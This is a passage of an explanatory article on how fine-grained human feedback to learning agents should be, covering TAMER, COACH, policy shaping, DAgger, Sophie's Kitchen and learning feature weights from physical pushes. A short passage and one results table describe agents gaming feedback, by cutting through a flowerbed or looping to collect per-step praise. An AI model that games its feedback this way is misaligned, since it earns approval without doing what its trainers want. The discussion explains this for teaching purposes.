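# At What Level to Teach an Agent: Human Feedback on Actions, States and Whole Tasks

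## What a teacher's feedback can refer to

A learning agent is a computer program or robot that changes its behaviour based on experience. People can teach an agent by watching what it does and telling it how well it is doing, and researchers have built systems that learn this way since the 1990s. Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to choose the actions that earn more reward. A programmer usually writes the rule that determines the rewards. When nobody can write such a rule, human judgements can replace it directly or serve as examples for training a second program to predict them. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train language models, usually by asking people which of two answers is better.

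A trainer who says "good" may mean the action the agent has just taken, the state it has reached, or its progress on the whole task. The granularity of a piece of feedback is how much of the agent's behaviour it refers to, from a single action (fine) to a finished task (coarse). Anyone who builds a teachable agent has to choose a granularity, because the agent must work out which part of its behaviour each judgement refers to, a problem called credit assignment.

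### A dog, a path and a garden

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) had people train a cartoon dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts on the bottom-left tile, and its house is at the top right. The left column and the top row are path, and the other four tiles are garden. The dog should reach the house by staying on the path, which takes four moves: up, up, right, right.

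The state, written s, is the situation the agent is in at one moment, which here is the tile the dog is standing on. An action, a, is a move of one tile up, down, left or right within the plot. There are 24 possible combinations of state and action, and a thorough owner could have an opinion on each. The dog's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, a trajectory is the record of its states and actions, and a segment is a stretch of consecutive steps within a trajectory. A feature is one aspect of a state, such as whether there are flowers underfoot or how many tiles remain to the door. An owner can manage without features on nine tiles, but a household robot's state includes the position of every object in the room, and its owner seldom cares about more than a few of them.

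The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. If γ is 0.9, a biscuit at the fourth move is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, of a biscuit at the first. If γ is 0, only the present biscuit counts. When a learner adds up future rewards with γ above 0, praise at the door also raises the value of the moves that led there. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) describes a 1994 system whose designers set γ to 0 so that each piece of feedback counted as a judgement of the action just taken.

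### One walk, judged at six levels

Suppose the dog goes up, right, up, right. It crosses the middle tile, which is garden, and arrives in four moves, as many as the proper route takes.

An owner who judges actions shouts "no!" at the second move. The feedback refers to a pair of state s and action a, in this case turning right from that particular tile. The same turn one tile further up would have been correct. The third move deserves praise by the same standard, because it takes the dog out of the flowers.

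An owner who judges states objects to the dog being on the middle tile, however it got there. The two owners differ more sharply if the dog turns round on the path and walks back towards the start. The owner who judges actions scolds it because the move is wrong, while the owner who judges states doesn't object because every tile it touches is allowed. For an earlier version of the task, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) modelled the teacher's feedback as depending on the tile the dog left, the move it made and the tile it reached. This model allows for both ways of judging, and the experiments found both kinds of teacher.

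"Not on the flowers" refers to a feature. It leaves out everything else about the middle tile, but it applies to all four garden tiles and the neighbour's garden. "Cutting across there was wrong" refers to the second and third moves together, as a segment.

At the door the owner may give the whole episode six out of ten, and the dog must work out which of the four moves lost it points. If the owner looks only at whether the dog got home and how many moves it needed, this walk gets the same mark as the proper one. After a month of such walks, the owner may also comment on the dog's behaviour in general, saying "you are getting careless" or "I have no complaints".

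### Time and content as separate dimensions

These six levels differ along more than one dimension. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and identified nine dimensions along which feedback can vary. One is temporal granularity, which ranges from a state (or a state together with its action) through a segment and an episode to the agent's entire behaviour. Another is content level. Instance-level feedback concerns particular behaviour as it occurred, feature-level feedback concerns some aspect of that behaviour, and meta-level remarks concern the circumstances of the feedback, such as a teacher's warning that poor eyesight makes small objects hard to tell apart. Such remarks cannot train the agent directly, but they can help a system decide how far to trust the teacher's other judgements.

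Formally, Metz and colleagues treat a processed piece of feedback as a target paired with a value. The target is some selection from all the states and actions that could occur, and the value is a number such as −1 or +1. For the shout of "no!" the target is the middle-left tile together with the move to the right, and the value is −1. Temporal granularity describes how long a stretch of behaviour the target spans. Content level describes whether the target contains complete states and actions or only some of their components. Since the two vary independently, the owner has something to say in every cell of a grid:

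| Stretch of behaviour | Judged as it occurred | Judged by one feature |
|---|---|---|
| One state or action | "Wrong turn." | "You are on the flowers." |
| Segment | "You took that corner badly." | "Too near the flowers along there." |
| Episode | "Six out of ten for that walk." | "Too many flowers trampled today." |
| Entire behaviour | "No complaints about your walks." | "Flowers are never for walking on." |

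The grid shows that a feature can be narrow in content yet apply very widely, so it is not simply a finer unit than a state. For this reason, Metz and colleagues suggest that a judgement about a feature may change an agent's picture of its task more than advice about a single step would. But features are hard to communicate because one correction changes many of them at once, as *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) points out. An owner who lifts the dog from the middle tile back to the path changes what is underfoot, which column the dog is in and how far it is from home, and the dog cannot tell from the lift alone which change the owner intended. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which separates the same two dimensions under the names granularity and abstraction, notes that people may also find it harder to judge an abstract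 feature than behaviour they have just seen.

The scheme puts a state and a state–action pair at the same level, but the example of the dog trotting back along the path requires separating them, because a teacher can judge where an agent is and what it does in opposite ways.

The time dimension has no fixed smallest unit either. A robot's action can be a command to one motor or an instruction to walk to the kitchen, depending on how its designers built it. In generated text, the smallest unit may be a single token (a word or a fragment of one), while a step of reasoning counts as a segment and a completed task as an episode. Giving feedback on every action can therefore mean making four judgments or many thousands.

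### Richness and timing

Richness is the amount of information that one piece of feedback carries, and it is easily confused with granularity. On the middle-left tile the dog can go up, down or right, and the owner wants only one of these moves. If the dog goes right, "bad" leaves two candidates, while "you should have gone up" leaves one. Both remarks refer to a single action, so they are equally fine-grained, but the second is richer. How much richer it is depends on how many moves are available. On the start tile, in the corner, the dog has only two moves, so calling one bad identifies the other as the right one. For a robot arm that can move in any direction at any speed, "bad" rules out almost nothing.

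Evaluative feedback only judges quality, with "good", "bad" or a score. Corrective feedback states or demonstrates what the agent should have done instead, so it also implies that the action was wrong, as Najar and Chetouani observe. Metz and colleagues capture this difference with dimensions other than granularity, including the teacher's intent, which may be to evaluate, instruct or describe, and the size of the choice set, which is the number of answers the teacher can give. A thumb up or down offers two choices, while the choices for a demonstration are practically unlimited.

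Coarse feedback can also convey a lot of information or only a little. A demonstration usually shows an entire episode, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also classes the emergency stop, in which a person halts the robot, as feedback on an episode. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares how far different kinds of feedback narrow down the reward functions that an agent could take to be the intended one. When the teacher could give only a few pieces of feedback, demonstrations were especially effective, and emergency stops ruled out the fewest reward functions.

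The timing of feedback is separate from its granularity. "Go up", said before the dog moves, and "you should have gone up", said afterwards, concern the same action and name the same alternative. Najar and Chetouani use "guidance" for advice about future actions and "feedback" for comments on past ones. For language-model agents that work alongside people, *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three phases, before, during and after the task, and lists phase separately from granularity. The owner could give fine-grained feedback late, by filming the walk and marking every move that evening, or coarse guidance early, by saying "go home, and keep to the path" before the dog sets off.

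That last remark is a high-level instruction, which names a goal and leaves the agent to choose the sequence of actions, whereas a low-level instruction names the next action. Teaching through goals, plans and general rules is high-level steering, and directing or approving actions one at a time is micro-management. People who supervise software agents now face the same choice when they decide whether to approve single commands or whole plans. The timing of feedback matters most when a mistake is hard to undo. Feedback at the end of the walk may stop the agent from damaging flowers tomorrow, but it comes too late to prevent today's damage.

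In practice, finer-grained feedback also tends to be richer and to arrive sooner. Zou and colleagues note that corrective feedback is often fine-grained and interactive but requires more from the user, while evaluative feedback is easy to collect but gives a less specific signal for improvement. If agents corrected at every step do better than agents that receive one score at the end, the advantage may therefore come from the smaller unit, the richer message or its earlier arrival. An experiment that changes all three at once cannot separate their effects.

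### Where the positions part

Whether a person should judge actions, states or finished tasks depends first on what people mean by their feedback. An agent may attach each "good" to its last action when the teacher was praising the tile it was on, or its walk so far. Metz and colleagues point out that even a score for a whole episode may reflect one striking moment. It is also unclear in advance how an agent should interpret praise. A reward-maximizing learner tries to collect as much of it as possible over time, while an action-signalling learner treats it as a message that the action was right. The people who trained the cartoon dog mostly taught as if it were an action-signalling learner.

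There is little dispute that finer feedback helps the learner, since it makes credit assignment simpler, but the size of the gain is less clear. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) asks whether two verdicts per trajectory are significantly better than one. For the dog's four moves, one verdict covers the whole episode, two cover two moves each, and four cover one move each, so segment feedback ranges from judging whole episodes to judging single actions. In October 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) still described the effect of segment granularity on learning as a fundamental question, for agents that must generalize across very large numbers of states.

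This gain has to be weighed against the teacher's effort, because judging every step soon becomes tedious and is impractical for many tasks. But a verdict on a long episode can take more effort than a verdict on a single step, since the teacher has to watch the whole episode and weigh its parts against one another. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* argues that people find segments easier to judge than either single steps or whole trajectories. For example, an annotator reviewing a recorded drive can rate the crossing of an intersection, then the reversing, then the parking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits Guan and colleagues with another compromise, which is to ask about single steps but present several from the same episode together, so that the teacher can see each in context.

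An agent can also game the feedback, earning good judgements without doing what the teacher wanted. A dog that gets a biscuit for arriving home can go through the flowerbed, while one that gets a biscuit for every step along the path can turn back and repeat some steps to earn more. Each level of feedback can be gamed in its own way, so a teacher who changes level to prevent one kind of gaming may allow another.

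The level of feedback depends on the agent's behaviour as well as the teacher's choice. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people recordings of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. Some answers addressed how the robot carried out the task, and others addressed the goals it should reach or what it knew about its surroundings. In their analysis, a robot that reaches its goal untidily leads people to focus on how it works, while one that behaves systematically but misses part of the task leads them to focus on its goals. The participants could only watch, so their answers show how people would like to teach, which may differ from what they do when a robot is making mistakes in front of them.

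## The case for judging each action

A teacher who judges single actions does most of the learner's credit assignment. When the cartoon dog turns off the path and its owner shouts "no!", the dog has one move to reconsider. If it got only a biscuit at the door, it might need many walks to find its mistake, because it would have to compare walks on which it moved differently. The owner shouts "no!" knowing that the turn leads into the flowers, so the dog does not have to discover this by trial.

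In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) built a training method on this argument, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In their view, an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects and responds within moments of seeing it, so each response directly labels recent behaviour as good or bad. The agent can learn from these labels by supervised learning, without tracing a reward back through a long history. The argument assumes that people intend their feedback as comments on single actions, which is only partly true. Researchers have since extended the argument to the steps of a language model's reasoning.

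### TAMER: predicting the trainer's response

Let H(s, a) be the number that the trainer would give for action a in state s, positive for approval and negative for disapproval. The agent cannot observe this function directly, so it learns an estimate of it, Ĥ. At each time step a TAMER agent first checks whether the trainer has responded since the previous step. If so, it subtracts the response it had predicted from the actual one and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the difference. It then looks at the new state and takes the action with the highest predicted response:

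a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

Here "argmax" means the action with the largest value. The rule has no term for later states or later feedback, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. A dog trained this way goes up from the start tile because it predicts praise for going up, and its calculation does not include the house.

The agent does not update Ĥ when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have looked away, or may be satisfied and have stopped giving feedback. Even if Ĥ is inaccurate, the agent behaves exactly as it would if it knew H, as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in each state in the same order as H. The agent also doesn't usually need to try random actions, as most reinforcement learners do. Punishment lowers the prediction for an action until another action's prediction is higher, and the agent then tries that other action. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about the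 best action.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks. In the first, nine people trained agents to play Tetris. An action was the final placement of a falling piece, and the agent placed fewer than one per second, so the trainers could judge each placement separately. In separately published instructions, Knox and Stone told trainers without a computer science background to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By their third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The best earlier learner on this measure cleared 5 lines in its third game and reached 50 only after about 120 games.

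Other programs eventually played far better. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best of many candidate players, cleared 586,103 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games and showed no learning in the first 500. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve their agents further. In Tetris, judging each action made learning very fast, but the agents stopped improving at a modest level.

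The second task was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to drive out of a valley. The trainer's forecast is valuable here because driving away from the goal is often correct. A trainer who understands momentum can immediately praise the car for reversing, while an agent rewarded only for arriving has to discover this by chance. Nineteen people trained agents over runs of 20 episodes. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned for total reward over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the human-trained agents did better than the 3-episode version throughout and better than the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, after which the 20-episode version caught up. Results also depended on the trainer, and agents taught by the five worst trainers did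 somewhat worse than the 20-episode version.

### Spreading a late button press over several steps

The car in this experiment chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody can react in less than 200 milliseconds, so a trainer's button press had to refer to an earlier action, and the press did not identify which one.

TAMER handles this by giving each recent step a share of the credit. The designer chooses a probability density f(x), which describes how likely it is that a trainer responds x seconds after the event. A step's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, which is the integral of f over the period the step occupied:

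credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from the end of the step to its beginning, counting back from the press

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was always between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every value in that range equally likely. Credit for a press is therefore spread evenly over the 0.4-second window that runs from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds before it. A step that overlaps this window by 0.1 seconds receives 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or a quarter, of the credit.

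| When the step took place, before the press | Overlap with the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

Suppose also that the press is worth +1 and that the agent's model holds a separate number for each of these steps, starting at 0. The agent multiplies each number by its step's credit and adds the results, which gives a prediction of 0 and an error of 1. It then changes each number by the error times the credit times a step size of 0.2. The numbers for the three credited steps rise to 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075. If the car repeats the same steps and the trainer presses again, the prediction is about 0.07, the error is about 0.93 and the next changes are slightly smaller.

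If the trainer meant only the step between 0.30 and 0.45 seconds before the press, 62.5% of the credit has gone to other steps. This does little harm while the car keeps accelerating in the same direction, but more just after the car has corrected a mistake, because part of the punishment for the mistake can fall on the correction. Repeated feedback should reduce the damage, since the intended step falls inside the window each time while its neighbours vary. Knox and Stone acknowledged that a press does not always refer to a single step, but they expected the effect to be small.

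The window also limits how precise feedback can be, because a person pressing a button in real time can only pick out a stretch of a few tenths of a second. Feedback on "each action" of a fast robot is therefore feedback on a short segment of its behavior. Slower tasks avoid this problem. In a Minecraft experiment, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) matched each response to the step before it, because each step lasted just over a second.

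### COACH: comparing an action with the agent's habits

TAMER works best if the trainer always gives the same response to the same action in the same state. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, then showed it behaving that way for two episodes. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog took an unnecessarily long way round, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the long way round.

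Participants rated each move from −50 to +50. The key comparison was the first step of the third episode, where every group rated the same move from the same tile. People who had watched the bad dog gave it an average of +9.8, those who had watched the alright dog −18.3, and those who had watched the good dog −10.8. The ratings depended on what the dog had done before as well as on the move itself.

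MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles a quantity known as the advantage. Let π stand for the agent's current policy. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards, and V(s) is the reward to expect if it follows π from the start. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better it is than what the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with three possible actions, whose values might be 0, 5 and 10. If the agent almost always takes the worst action, the value of the state, V(s), is about 0, and the middle action has an advantage of +5. Once the agent almost always takes the best action, V(s) is about 10, and the middle action's advantage falls to −5. A trainer who gives feedback this way therefore praises the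 middle action while it is an improvement and punishes it once the agent usually does better.

The dog experiment fits this account only partly. If a dog always takes the long way round, its first step is what it usually does, so the advantage of that step is 0, but participants gave it a clearly negative rating. The formula also implies that the dog that had got worse should receive the harshest ratings, and it did not. The results show that feedback depends on the agent's past behaviour, but people also seem to compare an action with the correct one.

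The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on the advantage is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Actor-critic algorithms normally have two parts: an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH the human trainer replaces the critic. After feedback f on action a in state s, the algorithm changes the adjustable numbers θ that determine the policy:

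Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

The gradient, ∇π(s, a), is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely, and α is the learning rate. Dividing by π(s, a), the current probability of the action, stops frequent actions from gaining an advantage just because the trainer sees them more often. For example, consider a simple policy with one number per action, where α is 0.05 and the dog on its start tile is equally likely to go up or right. Praise worth +1 for going up raises the number for "up" by 0.025 and lowers the one for "right" by the same amount, so the probability of going up rises from 50% to about 51.2%. Punishment would reverse the changes, and silence would leave the policy unchanged.

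Interpreting feedback as an advantage also gives a mathematical reason to ignore later feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses the fact that V(s) is the average of Q(s, a), weighted by the agent's probability of choosing each action. The average advantage in any state is therefore 0. This means the feedback the agent expects on all its later steps also adds up to 0 on average, so it needs only the feedback on its present action.

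TAMER and COACH can respond to the same praise in opposite ways. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot, to stay still when it could see a ball and to drive forward when it could see only a cylinder. Under TAMER, they used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay, which the algorithm added into a large number. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, and the trainer rewarded it once. The robot then drove forward. Suppose the agent predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 4.5 for driving. A single reward of 1 is much less than it predicted, so with a step size of 0.2 the prediction for staying falls to 4.2, below the prediction for driving. Under COACH, positive feedback always makes the action more likely.

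One of the researchers also trained the TurtleBot to perform five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the algorithm applied each response to the action from six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. It also credited older actions through an eligibility trace, a record of past actions whose weights are multiplied by a factor λ at each step. For ordinary responses of +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action two-thirds of a second older had about 36% of the full weight. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts.

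In one of these two, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and then gave a single reward of +4. For this larger reward, λ was 0.9999, so an action from a minute earlier still had about 83% of the full weight. Because the reward covered the robot's whole approach to the cylinder, this success owes as much to coarse feedback as to judgements of single actions. The trainer was also an expert who knew how the algorithm worked.

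MacGlashan and colleagues separated the effect of granularity from that of interpretation in a comparison that used simulated trainers on a small grid. The agent had to walk around a row of forbidden cells. They combined three learning algorithms with three kinds of feedback and ran each combination 99 times. The algorithms were TAMER, COACH and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that tries to maximize total future reward.

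| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only for reaching the goal or entering a forbidden cell | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Learned reasonably well with a longer trace |
| Praise for each correct action | Kept looping to collect praise | Did best | Did almost as well |
| Advantage of each action over the current policy | Mostly floundered | Never improved in 29% of runs | Did best |

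The second and third kinds of feedback both judge single actions, but TAMER did very well with one and often failed with the other. Fine-grained feedback is useful only if the algorithm interprets it the way the trainer intended.

### Policy shaping: counting labels

A learner can also treat "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is correct, without converting them into rewards. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assumed that the teacher knows the right answer but that each label reaches the agent correctly only with probability C, the consistency of the feedback. For each action in each state, the agent subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones to get Δ. The probability that the action is correct is then:

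P = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C is 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 80%, and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than coin tosses, and the probability stays at 50% however many the teacher gives.

This formula treats each action separately. But when only one action in a state can be correct, evidence against one action is also evidence for the others, so Griffith and colleagues give each action a weight of C^Δ × (1 − C)^(the sum of Δ for the other actions). On the middle-left tile, for example, the dog can go up, right or down. If going up has one more "right" than "wrong", going right has one more "wrong" than "right", and going down has no labels, then with C at 0.8 the weights are in the ratio 4 : 0.25 : 1. The probability that "up" is correct is therefore 4 ÷ 5.25, or about 76%. Another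 "right" for going up changes the ratio to 16 : 0.25 : 1 and raises the probability to about 93%.

If the agent is also learning from ordinary rewards, it multiplies the probabilities from its own experience by the teacher's and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the dog's own experience favours the short cut, with a probability of 60% for going right and 20% for each of the other moves. Combining these with the teacher's probabilities still gives "up" about 90%. As the dog gains experience, its own estimates become more definite and can outweigh a few mistaken labels.

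Griffith and colleagues tested this method, called Advise, on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The teacher was a program with a list of correct actions, so they could control how often it gave labels and how often the labels were wrong. They scored each method by how much more reward the agent earned than it did without feedback. With a perfect label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of the methods that first turned labels into rewards scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher labelled half the actions and 80% of the labels were correct, Advise scored higher in Frogger (0.22 to 0.09) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 to 0.25).

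In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested how consistently people rate single actions. They showed 90 online workers 100 short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, with one action per clip, then played the same 100 again without telling the workers. Among the 45 workers who could answer only "good" or "bad", the second answer matched the first 76.3% of the time on average. The other 45 rated each action from 0 to 10. They repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time, although 77.7% of their second ratings were within two points of the first.

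If a worker's errors were independent of one another, 76.3% agreement would imply a consistency of about 0.86, and a lead of two "right" labels would make an action about 97% likely to be correct. A few repeated labels could then correct for most of the noise. But the errors do not look independent, because in 15 of the 45 people who used two labels, the pattern of answers changed significantly between the first and second showing. Agreement also does not reveal mistakes that a person makes the same way both times.

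An agent also has to choose a value for C. In the games of Griffith and colleagues, an estimate of 0.55 when the true value was 0.8 lost most of the benefit of feedback. Overestimating C helped in those games, but it can leave the agent stuck on a wrong action when labels are rare. If C is set to 1, a single mistaken "right" makes the agent certain that the action is correct. Later processing can recover some of the information in inconsistent ratings. Yu and colleagues sorted each person's 0-to-10 ratings into a positive and a negative group and gave more weight to the clearer cases. TAMER agents trained on these ratings earned 4.22 more points than agents trained on "good" and "bad" labels, in a task where possible scores ran from −50 to 14.

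### Corrective labels and taking over

The extra information in a correction matters most for an agent that has learned by imitation. A dog that has only watched its owner walk up the left side of the plot and along the top has seen examples only from tiles on that path. If it slips onto the middle tile, it has no example to follow, and its next move may take it further from the path. Researchers call this growing deviation compounding error. Even an imitator that makes a mistake on only 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one, and a mistake puts it in states that the demonstrations did not cover.

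DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, addresses the problem by collecting labels for the states the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011, according to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021). The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then acts for itself, and the expert labels each state it visits with the right action. The learner adds these labels to the original examples, retrains on the whole collection and acts again. When the dog slips onto the middle tile, the owner adds the label "from here, go up", which the demonstrations alone would never have included.

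Labelling every state a robot visits is tiring, and people find it hard to name the right motor command when they are not controlling the robot. In later versions of the approach, a person watches the robot work, takes over when it is about to fail and hands back control afterwards. The person's commands during the takeover become corrective labels for the situations in which the robot needed help. Najar and Chetouani describe an earlier system of this kind, by Chernova and Veloso, in which the teacher could correct any wrong action as the robot repeated what it had learned from demonstrations. The person still has to watch throughout and react in time. It is also unclear what the robot should conclude from the steps the person lets pass, since some may have been correct and others merely harmless.

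Blocking an action requires less of the person than correcting it. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Saunders and colleagues in which a person blocks catastrophic actions before they happen, and the agent treats each block as negative feedback alongside its usual reward. This is one of the clearest uses for action-level judgements where mistakes are hard to undo.

Some evidence suggests that showing an agent the right action teaches it more than judging the action it took. In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011) had 16 undergraduates teach agents to balance a pole on a cart and to drive the mountain car. Each student taught once by controlling the agent and once by pressing buttons for reward and punishment. The agents learned better from demonstrations in both tasks. However, the sample was too small for statistical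 tests, and feedback did almost as well as demonstration when each was the second method a student used. The researchers concluded that people need more preparation to teach by feedback. Most of the students had played video games, but few had trained an agent with reward and punishment buttons.

### Learning the steps without the goal

The most serious objection to judging single actions is that the agent may learn which steps to take without learning what they are for. Suppose a fallen branch blocks the tile in the middle of the top row. A TAMER dog has learned that going up and then right earns praise, so it walks to the branch and keeps pushing against it until its owner has punished it often enough to make it stop. None of its predictions is about the house. A dog that had learned that the house was the goal could look for another route. Policy shaping avoids part of this problem by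 combining the teacher's labels with rewards from the task, but someone has to write a rule for those rewards, and human feedback is most needed for tasks where nobody can write one.

People can often recognise a good move that they could not make themselves, so an agent trained this way can become better than its teacher, although critics argue that it never can. Zhang and colleagues report that Warnell and colleagues used a version of TAMER to train agents that played the Atari game Bowling better than their trainers. Knox and Stone expected the information the teacher provides to limit an agent's performance, and the early end to progress in Tetris is consistent with that. The limit is therefore the teacher's ability to judge actions, which is weakest when the effects of an action are hidden or take a long time to appear. Knox and Stone suggested that TAMER might need changes for such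 tasks.

How the agent represents its actions also affects how much it learns about their purpose. In the Tetris experiment, Knox and Stone described each placement by how it changed the features of the board. When a trainer praised a placement, the agent learned to value that kind of change on any board, including boards it had never seen. Although the trainers were judging actions, the agents learned which features of the resulting state their trainers liked.

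## The case for judging states and their features

The Tetris trainers judged single placements, but their agents learned which features of the board the trainers liked. A teacher can also state such preferences directly. "The bowl should be on the table" and "keep off the garden" describe how the world should be, regardless of which action led there. The cartoon dog's owner then has to judge only nine tiles instead of 24 combinations of tile and move, and one remark about the garden covers four of those tiles. The remark still applies when a fallen branch makes the usual list of correct moves useless.

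This leaves the agent to work out which actions lead to the states its teacher approves of, by trial and error or by planning with a model of how its actions change the world. Judging states suits tasks where people know what result they want but not how to produce it. For example, almost anyone can tell a robot arm to keep a cup of coffee low over the table, even though almost nobody could name the forces its joints need to do that.

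### Sophie's Kitchen

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal let teachers comment on part of a situation in a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. Sophie, a simulated robot, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven and must learn to bake a cake. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use one object on another. The objects are flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. To succeed, the robot must put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven.

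Thomaz (2006), in a doctoral thesis also called *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, lists one solution that takes 28 actions. Many others work too, since the eggs can go in before the flour. A teacher who judges actions has to remember to accept both orders, while one who waits for the state "flour and eggs are in the bowl" gives the same verdict either way. A single feature can also cover many states. The kitchen has about 29,000 states, counting every combination of the robot's position, the objects' positions and the contents of the bowl and tray, although some never arise in play. "The bowl is on the table" is true in about 8,500 of them.

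The player taught the robot with a slider, dragging the mouse up for a positive message (a green bar) or down for a negative one (a red bar). Releasing the button sent a reward between −1 and +1 without pausing the game. If the player started the drag on an object, the reward was about that object. The instructions compared this to saying, "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about". A drag that started anywhere else referred to the whole situation. The robot learned by Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.75 and a small built-in penalty of 0.04 for every state except the goal. It treated every reward as a judgement of the whole state and the latest action, even when the player had chosen an object. The object rewards served only to show what people wanted to express.

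Eighteen people played, and at least 15 of them used object rewards. Thomaz had expected players to prefer commenting on particular aspects of a state, but many appeared to use object rewards to guide the robot instead. For eight players, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object the robot had last used. Fifteen players rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf. The robot had done nothing with it yet, so Thomaz concluded that these players were telling the robot what to pick up next. In interviews, some players confirmed this, while others had not understood what an object reward would mean. Later versions of the game added a separate signal for such guidance.

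Many players gave up object rewards as training went on, and several said the rewards "did not seem to be working". They were right, because the robot treated an object reward like any other. The experiment therefore shows that people readily single out one object when they can, but not whether a robot that understood object rewards would have learned faster. It also shows that rewarding an object is not always a judgement of its state, since a click on the bowl can mean "this is good" or "use this".

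### Learning weights from a push

For a robot to act on features, it needs to know how much each one matters. A common method gives every feature a weight and scores a trajectory by its weighted total:

R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, Φ(ξ) lists its features, each summed over the states it passes through, and θ lists the weights. The robot plans the trajectory with the highest score, so teaching it means changing the weights.

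Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, let people change them by pushing the robot. Most robot arms that work near people yield when someone pushes them and then return to the path they had planned. If an arm carries coffee too high above the table, its owner has to hold it down all the way. Losey and colleagues treat the push as evidence that the weights are wrong. The robot first bends its planned trajectory smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed, and takes the result as the trajectory the person wanted. It then compares the features of the two trajectories and updates its estimate of the weights:

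new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(ξ_wanted) − Φ(ξ_planned))

As in COACH, α is the learning rate. Finally, the robot replans the rest of its movement with the new weights. If a feature is higher along the wanted trajectory, its weight rises, and every later part of the plan that involves this feature changes too. Someone who pushes the arm down over one table therefore also teaches it to stay low over the next table.

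This rule assumes that the person meant every change the push caused, but it is hard to lower a jointed arm without also tilting the cup in its hand. Bajcsy and others therefore proposed a second rule in 2018, which assumes that a person corrects one feature at a time. The robot finds the feature that changed most and updates only its weight. Suppose α is 0.5, and a person presses the arm down towards the table and accidentally tilts the cup:

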